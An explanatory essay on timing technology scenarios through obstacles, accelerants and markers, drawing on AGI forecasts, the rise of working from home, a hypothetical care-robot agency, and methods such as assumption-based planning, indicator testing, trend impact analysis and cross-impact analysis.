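# Using obstacles and accelerants to judge when technology scenarios will arrive

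## What obstacles, accelerants and markers are

In scenario planning, an organisation works out several possible futures and prepares for more than one of them. Each scenario is a coherent account of one such future, not necessarily a prediction. Planners usually want to know when a scenario might arrive, and one way to judge this is to list its obstacles and accelerants. An obstacle is a condition that delays the scenario, or that people must overcome before it can happen. An accelerant is a condition or event that brings the scenario about sooner than existing trends would. Neither helps much with timing unless someone can observe it changing, so planners also look for markers, which are observable signs that an obstacle is clearing or an accelerant is at work. Some writers call markers signposts, indicators or canaries.

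In *The Timing of Future Scenarios*, the futurist Frank Diana (2017) describes how scenarios unfold in terms of obstacles, accelerants and markers, an idea that draws on older work in scenario planning, technology forecasting and the economics of innovation. Diana argues that technological, social, political and economic forces are converging, and that societies will pass through many small tipping points on the way to widespread automation. He considers the timing of those points "impossible to predict", but argues that obstacles and accelerants shape the path towards them, and that markers give some guidance about a scenario's direction and timing as it progresses.

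These claims are in some tension. If nobody can predict the timing, guidance about timing must mean something weaker than a date, such as a reason to move an estimate earlier or later. Diana's practice fits this weaker meaning. A member of his team at Tata Consultancy Services, an IT services company, described it in Mobile Enterprise Strategies' *Covid-19 and the Role of a Futurist* (2020). When people ask Diana for predictions, he often replies that the team does not make them. Instead, it identifies possible scenarios and tracks which are becoming more or less likely.

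### Diana's AI example

Diana's worked example, artificial intelligence, uses a single marker: growth in computing power. He lays a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil over his own curve of emerging futures, which gives three phases. The first is narrow AI, in which a system handles one use case and someone must set it up again for the next. Diana judged in 2017 that this phase was at its tipping point. The second is artificial general intelligence (AGI), when a machine can perform any intellectual task that a human can, which Kurzweil dates to 2029. The third is superintelligence, when a machine is smarter than all of humanity combined. Diana gives 2040 as its projected tipping point but adds that many people expect it much later.

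Diana does not attribute the 2040 date to Kurzweil, and it doesn't match his dates for superintelligence or the "Singularity". Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he had already predicted in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029. The publisher's text for his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, places superintelligence in the 2030s and the Singularity, when people connect their brains directly to AI, by 2045.

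*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs Kurzweil's argument for dating the singularity to 2045. The argument starts with a hardware trend, on which a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. It combines this with total spending on computing, which already exceeded 10¹¹ dollars a year when Kurzweil wrote, and a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society on a large scale. Unlike the hardware trend, the guess can't be checked in advance, and the date depends on it. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and spending stays constant, a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so a guess that is ten times too low makes the date nearly seven years too early.

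Diana himself acknowledges another gap at the end of the post, which is that one marker leaves out the many obstacles and accelerants likely to influence AI. He asks whether quantum computing might speed up the timeline and whether the growing ethical debate might slow it, but he does not answer either question or explain how a planner would combine the answers with the computing curve. The post states the idea clearly but does little to demonstrate it.

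Six years later, Diana (2023), in *Do Time Horizons Mean The Same As They Used To?*, put more weight on how forces in different domains interact. For example, he expects an ageing population with fewer children to speed up the development of care robots, because someone has to care for the elderly. He calls this convergence across domains the key driver of timing and the source of the greatest uncertainty.

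People often tell Diana that they do not want to focus on something ten years out, and he asks how they know it is ten years out. He would rather have them describe a desirable future and work backwards to the steps that connect it to the present (planners call this backcasting). He also wants them to keep scanning for signals of obstacles and accelerants, such as battery costs and an outdated grid for electric cars. Backcasting gives planners a sequence of steps but no dates, so any timing information has to come from the scanning.

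### An everyday example: working from home

The terms are easier to tell apart in a case whose outcome is known. A planner in 2019 might have written a scenario in which Americans do about a quarter of their paid work at home. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) reports that the share of full paid workdays done at home rose from under half a percent in 1965 to 7% in 2019. The baseline trend is the path a planner expects if no listed obstacle or accelerant changes it. Here it was a slow rise, and in 2019 it seemed reasonable to expect that rise to continue.

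Several obstacles had kept the share low. Zoom, Dropbox and Slack did not exist in 2000, and some tools of this kind work poorly without fast broadband. Almost no American home had fast broadband in 2000, but more than 70% of adults had it by 2018. Even after the technology improved, working from home carried a stigma, and most employers had little idea how well it would go. A single firm could not easily find out, because the answer depended partly on what its suppliers, customers and partners were doing at the same time.

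The pandemic was an accelerant because distancing rules and fear of infection made employers and workers try home working all at once. The share of work done from home passed 60% in May 2020. Most American workers found they were more productive at home than they had expected, and employers planned more home days where this surprise was larger. Barrero and colleagues also cite evidence that countries and regions with longer, stricter lockdowns had more home working in 2021 and 2022, which supports the view that the pandemic caused the change. But it could do so only because the tools and broadband were already in place. In 2000, the same shock would have met obstacles that people could not have cleared in a few weeks, however urgent the need.

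*The Evolution of Working from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) estimates that the share of paid days worked from home had been doubling roughly every 15 years before the pandemic. It reports a rise from about 5% to 25%, or 2.3 doublings, which would have taken about 35 years at the earlier rate. The latest results from their monthly survey, in *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), put the share at about 26% in July 2026 and the lasting rise at almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth.

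These estimates depend heavily on the baseline. Starting from 7% instead of 5%, with the same doubling time, reduces the shift to about 28 years. Using a straight line from 1965 to 2019 as the baseline increases it to about 150 years. A planner also has to avoid double counting. Better technology drove the slow rise before 2020, so the baseline trend already includes the spread of broadband, and adding it again as an accelerant would date the scenario too early.

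A one-off jump is also different from a faster trend. In 2023 Barrero and colleagues expected both. They reasoned that a larger market for remote-work products would attract more invention, so home working might dip slightly but would start to grow again from about 2025, and over the following decades would grow faster than before the pandemic. The jump has lasted, but the growth has not yet appeared. Between 2023 and the first months of 2026, the share of home working fell in all four education groups in the survey, for instance from 36.0% to 32.7% among people with graduate degrees. That period is too short to settle a forecast about decades, but it gives planners some reason to doubt that the trend became permanently steeper after 2020.

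### When one factor is both obstacle and accelerant

Diana (2020), in *COVID-19 As An Accelerant*, describes the pandemic as both an accelerant and an obstacle, although his technology examples there are of acceleration. Shortages of protective equipment raised interest in 3D printing, and the risk of future outbreaks made automation more attractive to employers. In another post from that year, Diana writes that firms might replace laid-off staff with machines, or the pandemic might hold back the capital investment that automation requires.

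A pandemic can lead employers to automate the jobs they have cut, which is an accelerant, and it can also reduce revenue and so shrink equipment budgets, which is an obstacle. Both can happen at once, and the net effect depends on which is stronger for a given industry and period. It therefore makes more sense to label mechanisms than events, and a planner can look for a separate marker of each mechanism.

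### Three dates that people confuse

Disagreements about timing often arise because people are dating different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

- **Capability existence** is the first time that a system with a given capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
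- **Operational deployment** is the point at which the capability becomes part of widely used products or workflows, before broad social effects appear.
- **Societal transformation onset** is the point at which the capability begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics.

Computer scientists typically forecast capability, while economists forecast transformation. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

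The gaps between the stages can be long or short. Video calls and shared online files were widely available in 2019, when people still worked 93% of their paid days away from home. Use then caught up within weeks. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming the same interval for AI. Software can spread through cloud services almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable systems might help deploy themselves.

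The distinction exposes a problem in Diana's AI example. The 2029 date is for capability, but in the same post he asks when AI will reach the point at which inaction threatens a firm's viability. That depends mostly on deployment, which computing power affects only indirectly. A firm could know the exact year of the first AGI and still not know when to invest.

### What a useful marker must do

Almost anything can go on a list of markers, so a planner needs a way to discard the weak ones. Asking three questions is enough to rule out most of them.

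A marker is more useful if it is visible early, because one that appears only when the scenario has arrived leaves no time to act. Visibility also depends on who is looking. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI is speeding up AI research, but the frontier laboratories are best placed to measure this and may be reluctant to share the results. Growth in computing power is easier for outsiders to track because they can follow hardware prices.

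A good marker is much more probable under one scenario than under another. The extraordinary level of home working in May 2020 was a poor marker because it was about as likely in a future where everyone returned to the office after the lockdowns as in one where many people never did. Employers' plans were more informative, because a firm that intends to go back to its old arrangements has little reason to plan for home days. Barrero and colleagues have data on those plans from July 2020 onwards, and actual home working has resembled them since mid-2022. Growth in computing power is likewise a weak marker of human-level AI by 2029, because computing would probably also keep growing in many futures where human-level AI comes decades later.

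*Does it indicate how much the date moves?* This is the hardest question to answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers are reasons to move the date earlier, but they don't indicate by how much. Someone who had expected a transformation in 2045 could move to 2040 or 2030, and both would be consistent with the recommendation. Barrero and colleagues could express the shift in home working as a number of years because they had half a century of baseline data and had already seen the jump. For a scenario that has not happened yet, planners have at best the baseline and must estimate the jump.

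## How scenario planners choose what to watch

Horizon scanning is the continuous search for early signs of change. An organisation that watches everything soon has more information than it can interpret. In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (2017), Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire propose writing the scenarios first, asking what evidence would already be visible if each one were on its way, and then looking for that evidence.

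### From a decision to a marker

Scenario planners start with a decision, because a marker is worth watching only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a home-care agency in an ageing country is deciding whether to build a training centre for carers, which would take 15 years to pay for itself. Its planners write scenarios for those 15 years. In one, robots do much of the lifting, washing and night-time checking that carers do now. In another, the country recruits large numbers of carers from abroad. In a third, families provide most of the care.

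The planners then work back from each scenario to the conditions it needs. For each condition, they ask what blocks it or could speed it up, and what they would see if that changed. They choose a marker and set a threshold, which is the value or event that will trigger a response. They decide what the agency will do when the marker reaches the threshold, and name someone to watch it. The table below applies these steps to the robot scenario, using illustrative figures.

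| Condition the scenario needs | What blocks or speeds it | Marker and threshold | Who watches | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can lift a frail person safely | Obstacle: injuries | Two independent trials in ordinary homes find no more injuries than with human carers | Head of nursing | Starts a pilot in 50 homes |
| Someone pays for the robots | Obstacle: public care insurance covers only human carers | The insurer publishes a draft rule that covers robots | Policy officer | Holds back the second half of the training centre |
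| Robots cost less than carers | Obstacle: high purchase price | An hour of robot help costs less than an hour of a carer's time for two quarters running | Finance director | Invites bids from suppliers |
| Clients accept robots | Obstacle: discomfort and loss of privacy | More than half of pilot clients still use the robot after six months | Branch managers | Extends the pilot to all branches |
| Agencies need robots urgently | Accelerant: shortage of carers | More than 15% of carer posts stay empty for a year | Personnel manager | Brings the next review forward by a year |

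Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. A threshold can be a single number or a level on a rating scale. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides for intelligence analysts, includes a chart of foreign currency reserves with a warning line and a grid on political instability in Zambia. The grid rates two dozen signs, such as capital flight and food shortages, in each quarter from 1984 to mid-1986. The ratings run from negligible to strong concern, so a reader can see several signs worsening together before any one looks decisive.

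The last column matters because a response takes time to prepare. In *The Art of the Long View for Large Organizations*, the scenario planner Peter Schwartz (2011) recommends that managers rehearse their contingency plans and act on early indicators. A rehearsed plan can also help in a future that no scenario described. Schwartz gives the example of a logistics company whose planning for avian flu helped it when an Icelandic volcano erupted.

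### Testing the candidates

Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of this kind. The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* describes a Cold War list of 123 types of action that a country in the Sino-Soviet bloc might take if it intended to wage war. Analysts called each type of action on the list an indicator and each observed occurrence an indication.

Pherson Associates defines an indicator of a development as a set of observable facts or events that would be very unlikely to occur together without that development. Many so-called indicators don't meet this standard. A writer in HSToday, a homeland security publication, complains that analysts present merely suspicious or noteworthy activity as a known precursor without first testing it against past cases.

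According to the slides, a good indicator should be observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. The care-robot table shows what can go wrong with each.

A marker is observable if the agency can collect the information. Injury rates are not observable if manufacturers keep them private. A valid marker measures the condition it stands for, which is why the table counts clients who still use a robot rather than robots sold, many of which may be unused. A marker is reliable if two people looking at the same facts would record the same thing. "Clients feel comfortable" is unreliable until someone defines comfort, just as Pherson Associates ask what an analyst means by "nervous". A stable marker allows comparisons over time. If the insurer starts to count motorised beds as robots, its figures will rise without any change in care.

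Uniqueness is the hardest quality to achieve, and the home-working figures of May 2020 lacked it. Pherson Associates suggest a way to check for it. Analysts write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and candidate indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is to appear under each scenario, on a five-step scale from highly likely to highly unlikely. They then move the indicators that best separate the scenarios to the top of the list and drop those with few "unlikely" ratings. These ratings are a rough form of the likelihood ratios a planner needs to update a scenario's probability.

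Empty carer posts, the last row of the table, do badly in this check. They are likely in the robot scenario, but also where families take over the work, and a country might recruit abroad because it has so many of them. The shortage may still be an accelerant, since it gives agencies a reason to buy robots. The agency can track it to learn how strong that pressure is, but not which of the three scenarios will relieve it. The insurer's draft rule separates the scenarios much better, because an insurer has little reason to write one unless robots are already usable.

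The draft rule's weakness, by contrast, is that it comes late. Proactive Worldwide (2019), a business intelligence consultancy, ranks indicators on a five-level scale by how long before an event they can be seen. Level one indicators appear less than a week before the event or during it. Levels four and five, which give the most warning, are usually the most valuable, but early signs are often less specific. A laboratory might demonstrate a lifting robot ten years before anyone uses one at home, but it might give the same demonstration even if the robots never became safe or cheap enough for home use. A planner therefore needs both early, ambiguous markers and later, more specific ones.

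Even a good list of indicators goes out of date. Pherson Associates warn that issues evolve, and that people under observation learn the indicators and adapt. For example, a robot manufacturer that knows the agency's threshold for trials could choose the healthiest clients to take part. Narrow or outdated lists can also reinforce analysts' existing views and make them more likely to discard new evidence.

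### Starting from a plan's assumptions

A planner can also begin with the plan itself and ask what would break it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out a method that RAND developed while helping the US Army to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Planners first identify the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan. They next look for plausible events within the planning period that would make each assumption fail. For the assumptions that turn out to be vulnerable, they define three things:

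- a **signpost**, an event or threshold that clearly shows that the assumption's vulnerability is changing;
- a **shaping action**, which tries to prevent the failure or, if the planners would welcome it, to bring it about;
- a **hedging action**, which prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

In the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing". The training centre depends on one such assumption, that people will still do nearly all hands-on care 15 years from now. Lobbying the insurer would be a shaping action, and designing the building so that the agency could rent out half of it would be a hedge.

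This approach keeps the watch list short, because planners can ignore any sign that doesn't bear on an assumption. Dewar and colleagues, for example, imagine a future in which the Army spends most of its time cleaning up environmental disasters. A nuclear engineer would want to know the technical signs of a coming reactor accident, but Army planners need to know only that one is plausible and that the Army might have to help.

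A signpost is defined as something that "clearly" indicates a change, and an Army workshop on four possible futures showed how hard that requirement is to meet. In one of these futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. Despite a concerted effort, the participants found no single incident that would signal its arrival. Dewar and colleagues argue that even seven UN interventions in a row would be ambiguous. They advise planners to collect supporting and opposing instances and to judge when the balance has become clear.

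Signposts were easier to identify for a future in which weapons proliferation had made America's long-range weapons ineffective. The first would be demonstrations of new countermeasures, and the next would be their arrival in the field. Planners know roughly how long a military technology takes to go from demonstration to deployment, so a demonstration lets them estimate approximately when the assumption that long-range weapons work will weaken. This is one of the few cases in the planning literature where a signpost gives an approximate date. The estimate depends on a stable development process, and surprises can still make it wrong. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, whose effect became clear only in battle.

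The method also includes a test of when to act. Planners estimate how soon the assumption could fail, how well they could foresee the failure, and how long their response would take to work. They can wait for the signpost if they expect it to leave enough time to complete the response. They should consider acting now if the warning would come too late, or if they expect no warning and could not respond quickly after the failure. Suppose the insurer publishes its draft rule one year before robots become eligible for payment, but retraining carers to work with them takes two years. The draft rule is an excellent marker of the scenario, but if the agency waited for it, the retraining would finish a year late.

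The method saves effort by considering each failure separately. With *M* vulnerable assumptions there are 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 combinations of failures, so ten assumptions would give 1,023 cases to study instead of ten. Dewar and colleagues accept that some combinations have effects of their own and deserve special attention, but they want these to be exceptions. Treating them as exceptions limits the method's use for technology scenarios if Diana is right that timing depends mainly on how forces in different domains interact.

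### Two organisations that watched markers

Dewar and colleagues retell the best-known case, which comes from a book by Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field off Norway. The investment was based on gas prices staying where they had been for nearly ten years, but prices might change if European countries dropped an informal agreement that limited the Soviet Union to 35% of their gas market. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy, opened up to the West and gained freer access to that market.

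The planners looked for people who might lead such a change, and their candidates included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. This very specific marker appeared several years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

It is much less clear that the marker helped Shell. Dewar and colleagues note that Schwartz gives no details of how the company responded to it. Shell took the actions he does report simply because the scenario was plausible. It worked to lower the cost of the platform, avoided overinvesting in new oil fields and declined to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier. The case is therefore better evidence for hedging against a plausible scenario than for watching signposts.

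The management scholars Paul Schoemaker and Shardul Phadnis describe a more routine system in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025). The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with goods other than weapons, set up what it called a strategic radar. Every quarter, 15 experts rated the relevance of signals in five categories. They cut a list of about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant, then debated these with managers. Online dashboards alerted leaders when a decision might need revision.

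According to Schoemaker and Phadnis, the radar detected a slowdown in companies' adoption of radio-frequency identification, the electronic tags that track goods in transit, and this let the agency adjust its logistics strategy sooner. They don't report how much sooner, what the adjustment was worth or how often the radar raised a false alarm. Schoemaker co-wrote all the studies they cite for the case, and according to their author note, he founded a company that specialises in scenario planning. The account may be accurate, but nobody independent of the method has confirmed the benefit.

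### Why the watching stops

Many organisations never get as far as the Defense Logistics Agency did. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe three that produced good scenarios but made little use of them. In about 1970, a small group of Shell planners in London wrote scenarios without involving enough of the company's top leaders, who ignored the scenarios, including one that anticipated the tripling of oil prices after the 1973 war. At an American transport company, managers held lively discussions about electric trucks but were reluctant to show the results to senior executives. One engineer explained that the staff had learned to argue from evidence and data, and that the scenarios might look like fiction. A city water utility gave its scenarios to operational managers who did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed a new exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

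These failures correspond to the right-hand side of the care-robot table. The London planners had foreseen the event, but nobody with authority had agreed to act on it. The utility's managers had scenarios but no list of actions. Thresholds might also have helped the engineer, because a claim about battery prices is easier to defend to executives than a story about the future. Schoemaker and Phadnis recommend linking scenarios to flexible strategies, continuous monitoring and clear rules about who decides what. They write that scenario planning became established at Shell only after training, coordination and a redesign of the company's whole planning system.

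People can also see a marker and misread it. On 7 December 1941, a submarine captain returning to Pearl Harbor heard muffled explosions and thought someone was blasting rock for a new road. Scenarios are meant to prevent such mistakes by making unfamiliar events easier to recognise, but Rowe and colleagues report the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's objection that they encourage managers to wait for the events they have already imagined and miss others.

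Schwartz's advice partly answers Mintzberg. He separates monitoring, a regular review of trends and data the planners have already chosen, from scanning, a broad search for new issues. Schoemaker and Phadnis add that a signal that fits none of the scenarios may be the most valuable, since it suggests the scenarios need revision. They list Shell, despite its "Greening of Russia" scenario, among the organisations that failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. But scanning brings back the problem of too much information, so an organisation has to limit the time it spends on both monitoring and scanning.

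### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Planners disagree about whether to say how likely each scenario is. Rafael Ramírez and others in the Oxford school of scenario planning hold that scenarios should be plausible and useful to the people who will act on them, and should carry no probabilities. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, including both Ramírez and Schoemaker, 2026) presents the method as a way to make better decisions "without trying to predict the future".

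One good reason for this position is that a planner may have no sound basis for a number. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody has a similar record of countries adopting care robots. Another is that probabilities affect what people pay attention to. If the agency gives its migration scenario 60%, managers may plan only for migration, treating it as the single forecast that the exercise was supposed to replace.

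Leaders can reject a scenario because it looks unlikely, as happened at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Chermack and colleagues recount that after a new director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005, the centre's planners wrote three scenarios that took account of growing commercial and foreign capabilities in space. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. SpaceX has carried astronauts for NASA since 2020. If the planners had asked those leaders how likely commercial human spaceflight was, they would probably have been given a very low number, which would have been a reason to stop thinking about it.

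But the leaders were already relying on an unwritten probability. An explicit estimate of 5% would at least have given their critics something to challenge and to revise as companies began to launch rockets. The scenarios did have some influence without numbers, since the centre later adopted one of their ideas, acting as an integrator between NASA and its commercial and international partners.

Smit and Moraitis, whose work Chermack and colleagues summarise, point out that scenarios often lack the numerical detail investors need to set a bid or time an investment. They combine scenarios with game theory and with real options analysis, which puts a value on the ability to wait, expand or withdraw. They apply this approach to an airport that can expand in stages and to a mining company planning acquisitions.

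The training centre shows why probabilities are hard to avoid. Suppose it costs 15 million euros and brings in 1 million a year. If carers use it for 20 years, the agency gains 5 million. If robots make it useless after ten years, the agency loses 5 million. Ignoring interest, and if these are the only two outcomes, building makes financial sense only if the chance of the robot outcome is below one half. An agency that builds the centre is acting as if the chance were that low, even if nobody has said so. The Oxford planners could fairly reply that the agency should look for a better option, such as building in two stages, before it argues about the odds. Even then, the agency would need some view of timing to decide when to start the second stage.

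Planners can resolve some of the disagreement by specifying what the probability is for. A detailed story about life in 2040 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so a probability for the whole story means little. The agency can reasonably estimate the chance that the insurer will cover robots by 2035, because that is a definite event with a date. Planners can also rate how likely a marker would be under each scenario, as Pherson Associates suggest, without assigning a probability to the scenario itself.

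Dewar and colleagues take a middle position on using probabilities. They tell planners to concentrate on what could happen rather than what will, but allow them to rank vulnerable assumptions by risk when the list becomes too long. Risk here is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it will fail within the planning period. They advise against cutting the list early, citing the disappearance of the military threat in Europe, which planners had once considered unlikely. The case for probabilities is stronger for a reader who wants to know when a scenario will arrive than for a manager who wants a robust plan, because any statement about timing is a statement about what is likely by a certain date.

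### What practitioners' reports cannot prove

*Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, from the US National Academies, sensibly counts a forecast as valuable if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. A case report can describe the decisions an organisation made, but not the ones it would have made without the forecast. Shell might have avoided expensive acquisitions anyway, and the Defense Logistics Agency might have learned about the slowdown in electronic tags from a supplier.

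Dewar and colleagues write that following a single plan over time cannot prove that a planning method works without a competing plan for comparison. They instead judge their method by whether planners find it useful, and by that test they call it a success. Dewar later acknowledged that it is difficult to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, and offered examples instead. In one, a manufacturer's plans in late 2000 assumed that the economic boom would continue. Dewar's team pointed this out and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had fully done so.

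Case reports on scenario planning tend to come from people who teach or sell the method and have little reason to publish failures. A report may name the one marker that came true and leave out 50 that did not. Without the full list, nobody can calculate how often the markers were right.

Artner, Girven and Bruce found in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016) that American intelligence agencies did not systematically evaluate indicators or similar techniques. The agencies seem well placed to do so, since they use indicators repeatedly and keep records. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used such techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes. The sample did not show whether their judgements were more accurate, and Artner and colleagues note that analysts might sometimes have reached the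 same conclusions without the techniques. The researchers recommend controlled experiments in which some analysts use a technique and others do not.

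## How to turn obstacles and accelerants into a date

To turn a list of obstacles and markers into a date, a planner has to estimate how long each obstacle might last and work out how the obstacles combine. How they combine can matter more than any single estimate.

### Waiting for all the obstacles or for any of them

The home-care agency might conclude that robots will spread once they can lift people safely, the public insurer pays for them and they cost less than carers. This scenario needs all three conditions, so it arrives when the last one is met. But robots, recruitment abroad or care by families could each end the carer shortage alone, so the shortage ends with whichever comes first.

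The simplest assumption about an uncertain wait is that its chance of ending in the coming year stays the same, however long it has already lasted. Clearing times then follow an exponential distribution. Suppose three independent obstacles each last five years on average. While all three remain, the chance that any one of them clears in a short period is three times the chance for a single obstacle, so the first clears after an average of 5/3 years, or about 1.7. The next takes another 5/2 years on average, and the last a further 5. A scenario that needs all three to clear takes an average of 5 × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) years, or about 9.2, while one that needs any one of them to clear takes about 1.7.

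A planner who estimated five years for the whole scenario because each obstacle was listed at five years would be more than four years too early. The error comes entirely from uncertainty about how long each obstacle will last. If all three lasted exactly five years, they would all be gone after five. Each obstacle has a 63% chance of clearing within five years, but the chance that all three do is 25%, and the chance that at least one does is 95%.

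These figures change if the obstacles share a cause. Positive correlation brings forward the average date of a scenario that needs all three obstacles cleared, and delays that of a scenario that needs any one of them cleared. If a single government programme would clear all three on the same day, the average wait is five years for both scenarios. If a shared cause and full independence are equally likely, the average is about 7.1 years for all three to clear and 3.3 years for the first.

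Shared causes are common in technology. In *Frontiers of the Future*, the futurist Theodore Gordon (2003) lists better instruments and communications among five sources of acceleration in science. Either could speed up work on many obstacles at once. A planner who counts three backup routes should also check whether they all depend on the same technology, such as one type of battery.

### Adjusting a trend for events

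A planner who has a baseline trend can consider what might change it. Mills and Bishop (2000) describe a method for this, called trend impact analysis, in *Applied Futurism*, a study note for actuaries. The analyst fits a curve to past data and extends it. A panel of experts then names events that could make the trend depart significantly from the curve. For each event, the experts estimate how likely it is to happen by several future dates, how large its peak and lasting effects would be, and how many years after the event the effect would begin, peak and settle.

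In Mills and Bishop's example, an event has a 15% chance of happening by 2000, 25% by 2010 and 50% by 2020. Its effect begins after two years, peaks at 15% above the trend after five years, and settles at 5% below it after ten. Such an event could be an accelerant at first and an obstacle later. To adjust the curve, the analyst multiplies each event's effect in each period by its probability and adds up the results.

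The planner still has to convert the trend's new level into a date. The same event shifts the date by more years when the trend is flatter. Suppose an hour of robot help gets 10% cheaper every year, and a new safety rule would add 15% to the price. The price would take about 1.3 years to fall back to where it was before the rule. If it were falling by only 2% a year, that would take almost seven years.

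Planners can also apply the idea directly to dates. Say the agency's baseline has robots becoming cheaper than carers in 2030. It sees a 40% chance that injuries will force a redesign and delay this by four years. It also sees an independent 25% chance that cheap parts from car factories will bring it forward by two. There are four possible outcomes:

| Redesign? | Cheap parts? | Year | Probability |
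|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2028 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 15% |
| No | No | 2030 | 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% |
| Yes | Yes | 2032 | 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% |
| Yes | No | 2034 | 0.40 × 0.75 = 30% |

The mean is 2030 + 0.4 × 4 − 0.25 × 2, or 2031.1, which is a poor summary because the change doesn't happen in 2031 in any of the four outcomes. A more useful summary is that robots have a 60% chance of being cheaper by 2030 and a 30% chance of not being cheaper until 2034. Mills and Bishop note that analysts commonly report the spread of results as well, which they can get by running the calculation many times with randomly chosen events.

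The sum also assumes that delays and gains add up. If cheap parts don't help a manufacturer in the middle of a redesign, the 2032 outcome moves to 2034 and the mean to 2031.3. The bigger weakness, which Mills and Bishop acknowledge, is that the list of events is certainly incomplete and experts may misjudge the events on it.

### When events change each other's chances

The redesign and the cheap parts were independent, but many events are not. Gordon and Olaf Helmer, a researcher at RAND, developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 to account for how events affect each other's likelihood. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes an early version, a game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Each card described a future event, and players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less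 likely.

In the full method, experts estimate the probability that each event will happen by a certain year. Then, for each event, they assume it occurs and give a new probability for every other event. This second step takes *n*² − *n* judgements for *n* events, so ten events need 90 and 40 need 1,560. Gordon warns that experts are likely to tire before they finish.

An expert's probability estimates have to be consistent with one another. Suppose one event has a 50% chance and another 60%. In 100 imagined futures, the first happens in 50 and the second in 60, so both happen in at least 10 and at most 50. The chance of the first event, given the second, must therefore be between 10/60 (about 17%) and 50/60 (about 83%). An expert who says 10% has to change one of the three estimates. Gordon considers what people learn from such corrections one of the main benefits of the exercise.

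A computer then plays the game thousands of times. It picks an event at random, uses a random number to decide whether it happens, and changes the odds of the others. For example, an event with a probability of 0.25 has odds of 0.33. If a second event would raise that probability to 0.60, or odds of 1.5, the computer multiplies the first event's odds by 4.5 whenever the second occurs. The share of runs in which an event happens is its new probability.

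Gordon illustrates this with two possible events in the chemical industry. In one, computer calculation replaces much laboratory research. In the other, which has an initial chance of 20%, returns on conventional research decline. The table of judgements lowers that chance to 5% if computers take over. Yet when Gordon makes the computer event certain and runs the program, the chance of declining returns falls only to 13%. The random order probably explains the gap. In about half the runs, the program decides whether returns decline before it reaches the computer event, when the chance is still 20%, and the average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. This is a serious drawback for someone interested in timing, because they need to know the order of events. Some later versions follow events through time instead. Gordon mentions one that John Stover used to simulate the economy of Uruguay.

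The chemical example also mixes up causes and evidence. A sixfold growth in plastics raises the chance of government intervention from 20% to 30%, while intervention lowers the chance of that growth from 15% to 10%. Both are sensible as claims about causes, since more plastic leads to calls for regulation and regulation holds back plastic, but they contradict each other as conditional probabilities. The first figure implies that both events happen in 4.5% of futures (0.15 × 0.30), and the second implies 2% (0.20 × 0.10). Gordon's limits do not reveal the conflict because they apply to one judgement at a time.

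### Steps that must come in order

Cross-impact analysis normally gives probabilities for a fixed year, whereas technology sequence analysis tries to estimate the date itself. The Millennium Project (2024), a futures research organisation, lists the latter among Gordon's contributions. *Practical Foresight Guide* (Jackson, 2013) compares it to PERT, a method for scheduling large projects. The planner draws the intermediate technologies as a network showing which ones lead to others. Technology sequence analysis assigns probabilities to the links where PERT assigns durations, and the network then gives a probable date for the final technology.

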